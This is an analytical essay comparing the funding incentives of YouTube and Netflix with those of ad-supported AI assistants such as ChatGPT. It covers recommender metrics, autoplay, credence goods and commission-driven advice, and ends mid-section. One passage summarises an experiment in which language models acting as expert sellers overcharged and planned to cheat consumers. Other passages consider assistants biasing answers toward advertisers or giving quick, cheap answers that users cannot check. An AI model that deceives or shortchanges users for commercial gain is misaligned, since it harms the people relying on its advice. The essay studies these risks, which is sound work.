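Advertisers care about what appears next to their ads. In March 2017 some of them began boycotting YouTube, and the company responded by removing ads from videos it considered questionable. Bergen and Shaw report that some channels lost millions of dollars. Creators call this the "adpocalypse". According to Kerkhof's 2021 draft, the rules that came with it required a video to be free of violence, sex and crime to earn money, and from early 2017 software automatically removed ads from videos about sensitive social issues, tragedy or conflict. Many creators said they had lost more than half their income. In February 2018 YouTube also stopped channels with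 fewer than 1,000 subscribers from earning ad revenue, so that it had enough information to judge a channel before paying it.

These rules give YouTube a financial reason to limit some of the content that critics accuse it of promoting. Many advertisers opt out of borderline videos, so every view of one is a lost chance to sell an ad, as Goodrow notes. A simple model in which each extra minute of attention earns the same amount leaves out this incentive.

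However, advertisers are asking for videos that are safe for their brands, which is different from accuracy. A careful report on a war can lose its ads because it covers conflict and tragedy, while a video that makes a false claim about a vitamin supplement might keep them. Creators also complained that the rules were opaque and caught videos with nothing wrong in them. The disruption to news was large enough that Kerkhof left the "News & Politics" category out of the study, so its findings about variety don't cover the subject where pressure from advertisers was probably strongest.

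Some creators turned to their audiences for money instead. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube 'Adpocalypse'*, studied creators who used both YouTube and Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a regular fee. After YouTube tightened its rules, these creators put more effort into Patreon, their fans followed, and toxicity on Patreon rose. Unlike advertisers, subscribers had no brand to protect. This counts against the idea that removing advertisers is enough to make content better. It doesn't prove that subscription funding makes creators more toxic, since YouTube's rules may have just moved existing material elsewhere.

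### How much to blame on advertising

Advertising gave YouTube a strong reason to want more viewing, and the company mentioned revenue when it explained its change to watch time. But advertising also funded YouTube when it maximised clicks, and still provided most of its revenue when it added surveys and demoted borderline videos. YouTube pursued different targets with the same kind of funding, so much of the harm that critics describe must depend on how a company measures success as well as on who pays it.

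Some of the improvements were also good for business. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, Goodrow writes, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. In that case, better recommendations also increased watch time, the measure that critics blame, once YouTube considered more than the next click. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, now describes the aim as long-term value to users, judged partly by whether people return, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. A subscription service would have much the same aim. The Mozilla Foundation doubts such statements and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't see how the recommender weights each signal, so they have to infer its priorities from what it recommends.

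The ideal comparison for YouTube would be an identical service without ads. YouTube Premium comes close, because its members pay a fee and YouTube earns no ad revenue when they watch more. If members got noticeably different recommendations from other viewers with the same history, that would be good evidence that ad revenue shapes the recommender directly. Goodrow's list of signals includes clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, but not whether the viewer pays. The audits described here don't compare members with other viewers, so they leave the question open.

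A researcher could test whether advertising affects YouTube's recommendations by giving pairs of accounts the same viewing history and buying Premium for one account in each pair. A difference in recommendations would be some evidence of an effect, but finding none would not rule one out. YouTube may well use one recommender for everybody, and if it tuned that system mainly on people who watch ads, advertising could also affect what paying members are shown.

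## The record of subscription video

A flat fee brings in the same amount however much people watch, so many conclude that a subscription service has no reason to compete for attention. Netflix is the best test of this because it streamed without ads from 2007 to 2022, and two of its executives described in detail how the company judged its software during those years.

### Viewing as a sign of who will stay

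In 2015 all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees, and members could cancel easily. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, therefore reasoned that raising revenue through product changes was much the same as giving members more value. They most wanted to improve retention, the share of members who stay.

Retention is hard to measure. Only a few percent of Netflix members left each month, many of them because a payment failed. Netflix compared versions of its recommender by assigning members to them at random in A/B tests, which typically lasted two to six months. If half the members in a test stay to the end and each group has two million people, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.05 percentage points, so Netflix could only just detect a real gap of 0.1 points. Even a gain of that size required a very meaningful improvement to the service.

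Netflix therefore also measured how long people watched. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had found that improvements in viewing time and in retention were strongly correlated, and viewing time was easier to change. They judged each version on viewing time and retention. In practice they probably decided many cases on viewing time, because tests in which only viewing time clearly rose were more common than tests in which retention clearly rose too.

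When retention rose without any increase in viewing, they assumed the gain was due to chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This was statistically reasonable, but it required stronger evidence for changes that made members happier to pay without making them watch more.

Counting hours also favours long series over films. A film fills one evening, while a series with 60 hour-long episodes can fill several weeks. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledged that counting hours gave far too much credit to long series, and that counting different titles probably overcorrected in favour of films.

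The system did bring some benefits that economists expect from subscriptions. By one of Netflix's measures, personal recommendations spread viewing about four times as widely across the catalogue as popularity alone would. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommendations brought viewers to niche videos that could never have attracted enough advertising on television. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year.

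Retention is a good sign of value only if members can leave easily. Todd Yellin, a Netflix product executive, told the podcast host Rob Markey that the obvious way to improve retention in the short term is to make the "cancel" button less obvious. A subscription service can therefore raise its main measure of success by making its product worse.

### Training the recommender on satisfaction

Retention is even less useful for training a recommender than for testing one. The signal arrives slowly, and it comes mostly from members who were already close to cancelling. In an engineering post, Netflix (2024) described using a "proxy reward" instead, a score based on what members do with each recommendation. If someone finishes a series and then gives it a thumbs-down, the score can count that as a failure despite the hours watched. Finishing a season in a single day counts as a strong sign of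 enjoyment, so the score corrects one fault of watch time but still rewards binge-watching.

Netflix reported that a new model can earn higher proxy rewards on past data but do worse on long-term satisfaction when members use it. When this happens, its engineers revise the proxy. They still judge satisfaction largely from behaviour, whereas YouTube also surveys viewers.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. About two months of updates to the recommender raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. The paper cites an estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would cut such days by 4%. The number of days played does not rise when someone watches a sixth episode in one evening, but it does rise when watching becomes a daily habit.

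### Switching off autoplay

When an episode ends, Netflix starts the next one after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. This feature, autoplay, is on by default, and members can turn it off only through the account settings in a web browser.

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) tested how autoplay affects viewing among 76 people in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers randomly chose half of them to turn it off for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023, and used a browser extension to check that they did. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who used the previous six months of viewing for comparison.

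Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day. Both groups watched more during it, perhaps because taking part kept Netflix on their minds, but daily viewing rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. Sessions had averaged 56 minutes, and without autoplay they became 17.6 minutes shorter relative to the other group's. The time between sessions did not clearly change, so people seem to have stopped earlier without coming back sooner.

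With 38 people in each group, a few heavy viewers could have shifted the averages. The records also cover only what Netflix played, and several participants said they used it to relax or fall asleep. An episode that starts after someone falls asleep counts as viewing, so some of the 21 minutes may have played while nobody was watching.

The study can't show whether participants were better off, because it didn't measure their sleep or how they felt about the time they had spent. Their opinions about autoplay were mixed. Beforehand, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically. One participant who had to reach for the remote each time noticed, "this is the 3rd episode". Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off.

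Some researchers argue that services use autoplay to earn more from ads. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Netflix adopted autoplay years before it sold ads.

### Programmes for people who are half watching

Will Tavlin's *Casual Viewing*, an essay in the magazine n+1, makes the more serious charge that Netflix produces programmes for people who aren't paying attention. Several screenwriters told Tavlin that Netflix had asked them to "have this character announce what they’re doing" for viewers with the programme on in the background. The A.V. Club's *The streamers' contempt for attention spans is getting harder to ignore* reports that the television writer Dylan Park-Pettiford recalled similar notes from executives. Interaksyon's *‘Second-screen’ shows* reports that European screen producers told Daphne Idiz about requests for repeated plot points and extra voice-over.

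These accounts come from people in different countries and agree on the details, so some executives very likely give such notes. How often they do is unknown. Writers may remember their worst notes better than their ordinary ones, and people who spoke up after the essay appeared had a reason to recall examples that fitted it. A proper measurement would compare scripts, for instance by counting how often characters describe their own actions in Netflix dramas and in dramas from other broadcasters, but none of these reports does that.

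Netflix describes its aims differently. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company admitted that it had used engagement as shorthand for the value it gives members. It wrote that "not all hours are equal" and defined quality by how much members love a title. That answers the general criticism, but it isn't evidence about what executives tell screenwriters. The timing also raises some doubt, because viewing had grown by only 2% in the first half of the year, and Netflix said in the same letter that it would publish its full viewing report once a year instead of twice. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* noted that the company had repeatedly stressed engagement before beginning to call it nuanced.

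The viewing reports couldn't settle the question. Tubefilter's *Netflix's notes for screenwriters reveal the flaws in its viewership reports* (2025) connects this weakness to Tavlin's essay. Netflix calculates "views" by dividing the hours watched by the length of the title. A film that plays to the end in an empty room therefore counts as a full view, and 100 people who give up on a two-hour film after 30 minutes count as 25 views.

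A subscription service does have a reason to make such programmes, because someone who puts Netflix on while cooking every evening may keep paying for it. But ad-funded soap operas repeated their plots for people doing housework long before streaming existed, and Tavlin's essay appeared about two years after Netflix began selling ads. Even if the practice is common, it would be hard to blame on subscriptions.

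### How Netflix and Amazon came to sell ads

In January 2020 Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, told investors that the company would stay out of advertising. He argued that Google, Facebook and Amazon had so much data about their users that Netflix would struggle to win business from them. He also wanted to avoid the controversy over exploiting users for advertising.

In April 2022 Netflix reported its first loss of subscribers in more than a decade. It had lost 200,000 in three months and expected to lose another two million in the next three. Hastings now said Netflix was open to a cheaper plan with ads. The company launched one in the United States that November for $6.99 a month, less than three years after Hastings had rejected the idea.

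Netflix kept its ad-free plans, but avoiding ads became more expensive. At first, the cheapest American plan without ads cost $9.99 a month, $3 more than the plan with ads. Netflix closed the $9.99 plan to new members in July 2023, which left $15.49 as the lowest ad-free price. In January 2025 it raised that price to $17.99 and the price of the plan with ads to $7.99. New members then paid $10 a month more to avoid ads, although they also got a better plan than the old $9.99 one. Netflix raised American prices again in 2026.

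Economic theory predicts that a service offering plans both with and without ads will keep the plan with ads clearly worse. But in 2023, Netflix gave its plan with ads sharper video and let members watch on two screens at once. It widened the gap between the plans mainly through price.

Amazon gave its customers less choice than Netflix did. In January 2024 it made ads the default on Prime Video for its American members, who had to pay an extra $2.99 a month to keep the ad-free service they already had. Netflix showed ads in films and series only to members who chose its cheaper plan.

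Netflix said in November 2025 that its ads reached more than 190 million people a month. Its figure in May had been 94 million, but that was a count of accounts and the later figure was an estimate of viewers, so the two don't show that the audience doubled. In October 2026 the company cut its forecast for the year's ad revenue from about $3 billion to $2.7 billion because some of its ad products were late. *Netflix ad revenue forecast drops to $2.7B as partner integrations slip* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad revenue would still grow by more than 80%. It would be only about 5% of the $51.1 billion that Netflix expects in total revenue.

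Netflix probably wants that share to grow. Emarketer analyst Ross Benes called the lower forecast concerning because the company is under pressure to find revenue beyond subscriptions (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*).

Ads also change how much a service earns from an hour of viewing. In an invented example, each hour on the plan with ads contains eight ads, and advertisers pay 2.5 cents per household for each one. A household that watches 30 hours a month brings in $6 on top of its fee. Another ten hours would add $2, but would add nothing on an ad-free plan.

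### Whether the programmes changed

Since 2022 Netflix has added several kinds of programme that suit advertisers. It began showing live events in 2023 and now has American football, baseball and wrestling. Netflix told shareholders that advertisers were strongly interested in these events. It has also added video podcasts and shows by YouTube creators such as Mark Rober.

Live events bring in subscribers too. In 2026 they account for just over 5% of Netflix's spending on content but only about 1% of viewing hours, which makes them roughly five times as expensive per hour watched as the average programme. Yet live events produced six of the ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years, so a service funded entirely by fees would also have good reason to buy them. The podcasts and creators may be a response to competition from YouTube.

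It is therefore hard to tell whether advertising has changed what Netflix makes, and by how much. Kerkhof could isolate the effect of ads on YouTube because the ten-minute rule affected some creators more than others. Netflix commissions programmes for a worldwide audience, so it has no obvious group of programmes unaffected by ads. When the ad plan reaches 12 more countries in March 2027, researchers could compare local programmes there with those in countries still without it. Even that comparison might miss an effect if Netflix already chooses programmes with future advertisers in mind.

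### Which pressures a subscription removes

When Netflix relied on fees alone, no advertiser could withdraw money because it disliked a programme. YouTube's creators faced that risk in 2017. Netflix still tried to increase viewing, but to keep subscribers rather than to sell ads.

Recent figures suggest that a subscription service can retain members without getting them to watch more. Netflix had about 302 million paid memberships at the end of 2024 and more than 325 million a year later, but total viewing grew by only 1.5% in 2025, so the average membership accounted for fewer hours. Cancellations nevertheless fell in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026). Netflix's campaign against password sharing may explain part of the drop in hours per membership, since people who once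 borrowed an account now have their own. Still, a subscription service can do well while viewing per member falls, which would be much harder for a service whose ad revenue depends on hours watched.

Shareholders can push a streaming company to increase viewing even when its customers pay a flat fee. Euronews' *Netflix shares drop on slowing engagement and revenue growth* (2026) linked October's fall in Netflix's share price partly to weaker engagement.

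Owners who expect rapid growth can push a subscription service towards advertising. Netflix streamed without ads for 15 years, then launched a plan with them about seven months after reporting its first loss of subscribers in a decade. Members can still pay to avoid most ads, but the company now gains from selling more of them. Smaller services such as the Criterion Channel still rely on subscription fees alone. An ad-free business can last, but probably more easily if its owners don't expect rapid growth.

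## Deciding which lessons from video carry over

Netflix and ChatGPT both sell a cheaper plan with ads and more expensive plans without them, so their owners face similar commercial pressures. But people watch Netflix to enjoy themselves and mostly use ChatGPT to get something done. Some lessons from video therefore don't apply to a product that gives advice.

### Time people enjoy and time they would rather save

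People watch a film because they enjoy the two hours it takes, but someone who asks an assistant how to fill in a tax form would rather finish in one message than in ten. Watch time was at least a rough guide to what YouTube's viewers valued. The number of messages can be a worse guide to what an assistant's users value, because it rises when a vague answer makes them ask three follow-up questions.

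OpenAI publishes data that help estimate how much ChatGPT use resembles entertainment. Each month, a language model sorts a million requests from adults on individual plans by topic. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The exact level is uncertain because an earlier OpenAI paper, which used a different sample, had already put work-related requests below 30% in June 2025.

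Requests unrelated to work are often practical, such as a question about a rash or a child's homework. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026, writing 21.4% and technical help 4.6%. Southern (2026) found in *ChatGPT Data* that looking things up is about as common as writing. The remaining requests, roughly a quarter, are for images and other media (8.8%), self-expression, and anything the classifier couldn't categorize.

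A quarter is probably too high for entertainment, because people also make images for practical reasons. The low estimate comes from the 2025 study, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If half of today's media requests are for fun, and the share of personal talk and games has doubled since 2025, the total is about 9%. Even on the generous estimate, people use ChatGPT for practical help far more than for entertainment.

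Companionship and casual chat are the closest match to video, because people enjoy the conversation itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites survey findings that 16% of American adults have used AI for companionship and that 52% of American teenagers regularly do. Companionship can still make up a small share of messages, since these figures count people, and OpenAI's data leave out anyone under 18. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser, but its use as a companion gradually rose.

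*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five apps that offer companionship as their main product. It found features borrowed from games and many "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. The lessons from autoplay and binge-watching probably apply to companion apps with little change. Removing ads wouldn't necessarily help, since Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, sells subscriptions.

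### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which people can inspect before they pay, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third type, the credence good, whose quality the buyer can't reliably judge even after using it.

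Viewers know by the end of a film whether they enjoyed it, as drinkers do with wine. Insurance advice is a credence good, which means buyers often can't judge its quality even after using it. The traveller whose assistant left out Northway's exclusion for heart conditions would find out only after making a claim. Most travellers never make one, so they would stay satisfied with the advice even though it was bad.

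Users can check some answers, for example by running the code or cooking the recipe. Advice on a decision is harder to check because users rarely learn how the alternative would have turned out. Making decisions is now the most common use of ChatGPT at work in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests, and requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*.

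Experts often exploit customers who can't judge their work. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The paper uses a car with a faulty cooler to illustrate three kinds of fraud. A mechanic can replace only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler (undertreatment), replace the cooler when a new gasket would do (overtreatment), or replace the gasket and charge for a new cooler (overcharging).

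In the theory they review, a mechanic has no reason to cheat if customers can see which repair they received and the mechanic makes the same profit on either one. An assistant without advertisers is in a similar position when it discusses other companies' products, since its maker earns the same fee whichever insurer the traveller picks. If Northway pays the maker for customers, the maker has a reason to favour Northway. This is a stronger argument for subscriptions than any in the evidence from video, because video services rarely advise anyone on a purchase.

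Subscriptions create a risk of undertreatment. The company pays for the computing behind each answer, so it can save money by giving a quick answer to a question that needed a careful one, and the user may not notice. Charging by use removes that saving but makes overcharging possible. Companies often bill by the token, a short piece of text, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) warns that customers can't easily verify how many tokens they used.

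*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how language models behave as expert sellers. In each round, four experts competed for four consumers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer. The treatment that solved either problem cost the expert 6, and the one that solved only the small problem cost 2. Honest treatment would create an average gain of 6 for expert and consumer combined. Always giving the cheaper treatment would halve that gain, because it solves only half the problems.

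When models played both experts and consumers, and experts weren't liable for failures, no consumer bought successfully. The experts charged too much and planned to cheat, and the consumers stayed away. Instructing the experts to care about consumers reduced the cheating. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its goals. Many chose goals that took the total gain into account, and the market did better than one with only human experts, but only when consumers could see those goals. The experiments used one-off encounters, so they leave out the hope of repeat business that might keep a real company honest.

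### Ads about the decision in hand

A car commercial in the middle of a comedy takes up the viewer's time but has nothing to do with the plot. ChatGPT, by contrast, matches ads to the conversation, so the ad and the answer often concern the same decision, and the answer can affect what the ad earns. If a user asks whether they need travel insurance and the assistant correctly says no, the user is unlikely to click on the insurance ad below.

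A YouTube creator who reviews cameras while earning money from a camera maker has much the same conflict of interest, and so does a film that features a sponsor's car. These cases are a better guide to assistants than ordinary commercials, but they are a side issue in the economic models and audits of video.

Users can also reveal more to an assistant than to a video service. Netflix learns little about viewers beyond what they watch and when they stop, whereas someone asking an assistant for advice may describe their health, budget and worries. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT may select ads using saved memories as well as past chats if the user has turned on memory and personalised ads. An advertiser pays more to reach a person who has just described a need.

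An AI assistant can also respond to a person's doubts. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares this to talking to a textbook's author instead of reading the textbook. The essay cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI about as persuasive as people. A company could therefore give every user something like a capable salesperson at little cost. But users have defences that viewers lack, such as asking about a product's drawbacks or cheaper alternatives, and these help if the assistant answers honestly.

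### Answers that nobody else sees

Everyone who watches an episode of a drama sees the same version, so if Netflix changed a scene to please a sponsor, critics could point to it and viewers could check. YouTube's recommendations are personal, but the videos are public, so researchers could at least rate the recommended videos.

An assistant writes each answer for one person, often drawing on earlier chats, and nobody else may read it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that many ChatGPT users already believed they were seeing paid placements before OpenAI began testing ads. They could not reliably check this from their own conversations, because an honest assistant will also sometimes recommend an advertiser. Public embarrassment therefore restrains an AI company less than a film company, unless somebody collects many answers and compares them.

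### What each answer costs

Once a film is in the catalogue, streaming it to another viewer costs almost nothing, but an assistant has to compute every answer. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent. Someone who asks 300 questions a month leaves the company $17, while someone who asks 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. With a flat fee, the company earns more from light users, as a gym does. It wants people to find the assistant useful enough to renew, but has less reason than Netflix to want them to spend more time on it.

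This is good for honesty where it discourages padding and needless follow-up questions, but it also encourages the company to ration use. ChatGPT's free users get fewer daily messages if they turn ads off. In early 2026 the developer Simon Willison noted that plans also differed in their context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window was 16,000 tokens on Free, 32,000 on Go and Plus, and 128,000 on Pro. The gap may partly reflect cost and may partly be a way to sell upgrades.

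Additional use can bring in ad revenue, but perhaps not always enough to cover its cost. In 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 1,300 each per year. If people still write at that rate, OpenAI's pre-holiday ad revenue of about $1.70 per weekly user comes to 0.13 cents per message. That average includes many users who see no ads, so the figure is higher for those who do. Outsiders don't know what an answer costs, so they can't tell whether the average additional message makes or loses money.

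The average also hides large differences between topics. Under pay-per-click, a long chat about a breakup may earn nothing, while two messages about mattresses may earn a lot. A company running an ad-funded assistant therefore has a stronger reason to steer conversations toward purchases than to prolong them. YouTube, by contrast, can show ads during almost any popular video, so more viewing usually means more revenue. The assistant company's incentive could change if advertisers begin to pay mainly for being seen, as they do for much of television.

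### How each lesson fares

The table applies these differences to the main findings from the video record.

| Lesson from video | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth pushes a subscription company towards ads | Carries over | The pressure comes from owners and costs, whatever the product |
| A company with both kinds of plan gains by keeping the cheap one worse | Carries over | Message limits and model quality give it more ways to do so |
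| Services show ads until users leave, and ignore annoyance that drives nobody away | Carries over | Users who rely on an assistant's memory of them may be slower to leave |
| A service improves whatever it measures, including the measure's faults | Carries over | Assistants also learn from signs of user approval |
| Ads make every extra hour valuable | In part | Answers cost money, and clicks depend on the topic |
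| A flat fee still leaves a reason to chase use | In part | Renewal matters, but heavy users are expensive |
| Subscribers who stay are getting good value | In part | They can judge convenience and tone better than accuracy |
| Advertisers push for content that is safe for their brands | In part | A company can withhold ads from a sensitive chat without changing the answer |
| Ads favour broad tastes over expensive niche programmes | Fails | One model can answer common and rare questions at similar cost |
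| Ads annoy people but leave the programme intact | Fails | A payment could change the advice itself |

Video's lessons about how companies behave when they need money carry over to AI assistants. The comparison fails for content, where honesty matters most, and search engines and commission-paid advisers offer better evidence there.

### Search engines

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, their own system's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They argued that a search company selling phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They also worried that a search company could introduce a subtler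 bias by slightly raising the results of friendly companies, which hardly anyone could detect.

Google started selling search ads two years later. It labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results, and there is no good public evidence that advertisers can buy a higher place in those results. In that respect the warning has so far proved too pessimistic. But the ads became harder to recognise, as the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies in a 2013 letter. It cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers failed to tell the top ads from other results.

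Product search changed more. Before selling shares in 2004, Google told investors that users could trust its shopping results to be unbiased because merchants hadn't paid to be included. In 2012 it began charging merchants, and the American listings became ads. It brought back some free listings in 2020. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in general search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. A promise about advertisers alone wouldn't cover this kind of bias, which favoured Google's own business.

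Search resembles an assistant more closely than video does in that people type what they need, want to finish quickly, and see ads that match their request. Search also suggests how a promise to keep ads separate from results can weaken even if nobody sells the ordinary results, because ad labels can become less noticeable and more sections of the page can become paid. However, a search page shows several sources, so users can skip an ad and compare, while an assistant often gives one combined answer, which leaves them less to compare.

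Search offers little evidence on subscriptions because almost nobody pays for it. Neeva, an ad-free search engine that charged a fee, closed its consumer service in 2023. To learn what happens when a company moves between fees and ads, people still need to study the history of video services.

### Advisers who earn commissions

Financial advisers often earn money from the companies whose products they recommend. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled this in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). In a simplified version, a customer must choose between products A and B, only one of which is suitable. The adviser knows more than the customer and believes that A is suitable with probability q. The sellers pay the adviser commissions of f_A and f_B. The adviser also values a suitable sale w more than an unsuitable one, because of conscience, legal liability or the risk of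 losing customers.

Recommending A brings the adviser f_A + qw on average, and recommending B brings f_B + (1 − q)w. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever q is at least ½ − (f_A − f_B)/(2w). If both sellers pay the same, the threshold is 50% and the advice is unbiased. If A pays $40 more and w is $100, the threshold falls to 30%, so the adviser sometimes recommends A when B is more than twice as likely to suit the customer. If w is only $50, the threshold falls to 10%.

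Bias therefore depends on the difference between the payments and on how much the adviser loses by being wrong. That loss is small for credence goods, because customers who never discover bad advice can't punish it. Equal commissions can still bias the adviser toward recommending a purchase, because no seller pays the adviser to suggest buying nothing. The formula leaves this out, since it covers only the choice between A and B.

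Disclosing a commission can help by making customers wary. If every value of q is equally likely, an unbiased adviser's recommendation of A is right 75% of the time. If a commission lowers the adviser's threshold to 30%, the recommendation is right 65% of the time. Customers who see the commission will pay less for A, so its seller gains less by offering a commission. If the commission is hidden, the seller can raise it without lowering what customers will pay. In the model, disclosure therefore tends to reduce commissions.

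Disclosure does much less for customers who trust the advice anyway. It can also have drawbacks. Inderst and Ottaviani point out that commissions are sometimes efficient because they can direct customers towards the seller with lower costs. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), they add that commissions can pay advisers to find out what wary customers need. But when customers naively believe the advice is unbiased, high commissions become a way to exploit them, and disclosure or a ban can protect them.

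Field evidence supports the concern about bias. A study by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, found that life insurance agents in India commonly recommended products that raised their commissions. In one setting, they recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. The study also found that when India required agents to disclose commissions on one type of product, they shifted to another with higher commissions and no such rule. American doctors who bought MRI scanners and could bill for the scans ordered many more scans.

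Reputation works better when customers can compare experiences. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved how experts treated their customers, but giving customers a way to diagnose their own problem did not. Ratings should help less when customers can't tell that the advice was bad.

The model describes an assistant only if payments influence its answers, and OpenAI has promised they won't. It still helps show what puts pressure on that promise. Advertisers bid different amounts for clicks or purchases, and these bids resemble commissions. OpenAI currently has a lot to lose by breaking the promise, since a scandal that cost it about 4% of its other revenue would outweigh all its ad revenue at the pre-holiday rate. That deterrent weakens as ads become a larger part of the business, and it depends on somebody finding out that the promise was broken.

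### What video still adds

The best argument for the video comparison is that it covers the whole business. Netflix moved from fees alone to fees and ads, YouTube uses both, and executives at both companies have described what they measured and why. Britain also changed how financial advice is funded when it banned commissions on investment advice in 2013. But a human adviser sees few clients, while video services and assistant makers can tune a product on the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people.

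A column in The Japan Times in August 2025 made the usual argument that subscriptions lead companies to make assistants as useful as possible, while ads would draw them into competing for attention. Netflix's years without ads count against the first claim, because the company worked hard to increase viewing even though it earned nothing extra from each hour. The second claim is plausible for companionship but less so for practical questions, where an advertiser may gain most from a short conversation that ends in a purchase.

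Someone choosing prices and plans should therefore start with video. Search is a better guide to placing and labelling ads, and commission-paid advice is a better guide to the risk that sponsors influence a recommendation. Video's record with autoplay and watch time will become more relevant if self-expression grows from a small share of ChatGPT requests to a large one. OpenAI's monthly data would show that change. For a company that sells companionship, video's record is already the better guide.

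## Choosing plans, prices and the amount of advertising

In early December, at the holiday peak, ChatGPT's ads were earning $3 billion a year at an annual rate, or about $2.50 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The Go plan costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, as much as ads earn from 96 average users. If another 1% of weekly users bought Plus, OpenAI would earn almost as much from them as from all its ads at the December rate.

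Ads earn more than $2.50 from each person who sees them, because that average includes many users who see none. If half of the weekly users see ads, each of those users brings in $5. Subscribers also probably cost more to serve, since they get higher limits and use the product more.

Even so, ads don't yet pay for the free plan. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who put ad revenue at about $1 per free user a year and the cost of computing that user's answers at about $5. Their paper came out before the holiday peak, but even the December figure of $2.50 would cover only half of that cost. OpenAI fairly describes advertising as helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people, but for now most of the money for free users has to come from elsewhere. Its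 projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user, 16 times the December figure.

### What advertisers get for their money

OpenAI could try to reach $40 by showing more ads. The price of a thousand ad views reportedly started at $60 and had fallen to between $15 and $40 by the time ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Keyword. At $25 per thousand views, earning $40 from one person takes 1,600 ads a year. The average weekly user sent about 1,300 messages a year in 2025, so OpenAI would have to show more than one ad per message.

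The current ad load is much lighter. The search marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads in ChatGPT on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Questions unrelated to buying anything presumably get far fewer ads.

The alternative is to charge more for each ad, but advertisers may already be paying too much. Kaiser and Schulze found that in the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought online shops $0.89 in sales on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. A shop would have to pay about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click to get the same return as on Google. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click, nearly twice the average sales from a visit. That account may not be typical, and some advertisers may accept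 a loss while they experiment or hope that people will come back and buy later. But if the price fell to $0.26, a free user would have to click 19 ads a year instead of three to cover $5 of computing.

Ads may also change how people use the assistant. Kaiser and Schulze followed 1,898 shops for 60 weeks and compared countries where ChatGPT had introduced ads with the European Union, where it hadn't yet. They used visits from ordinary Google results to account for changes that affected a shop or a country as a whole. When ads arrived, free visits to shops from ChatGPT's ordinary links fell by an estimated 6 to 8%, although the remaining visitors bought at the same rate. Some people may have clicked an ad instead of an ordinary link. If others stopped asking ChatGPT what to buy, the ads reduced the number of questions that advertisers pay for.

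Poor returns give a company a reason to make its ads more persuasive. The obvious way is to put them inside the answers, which Rijo notes could make people trust ChatGPT less.

### What a company offers when it can only charge fees

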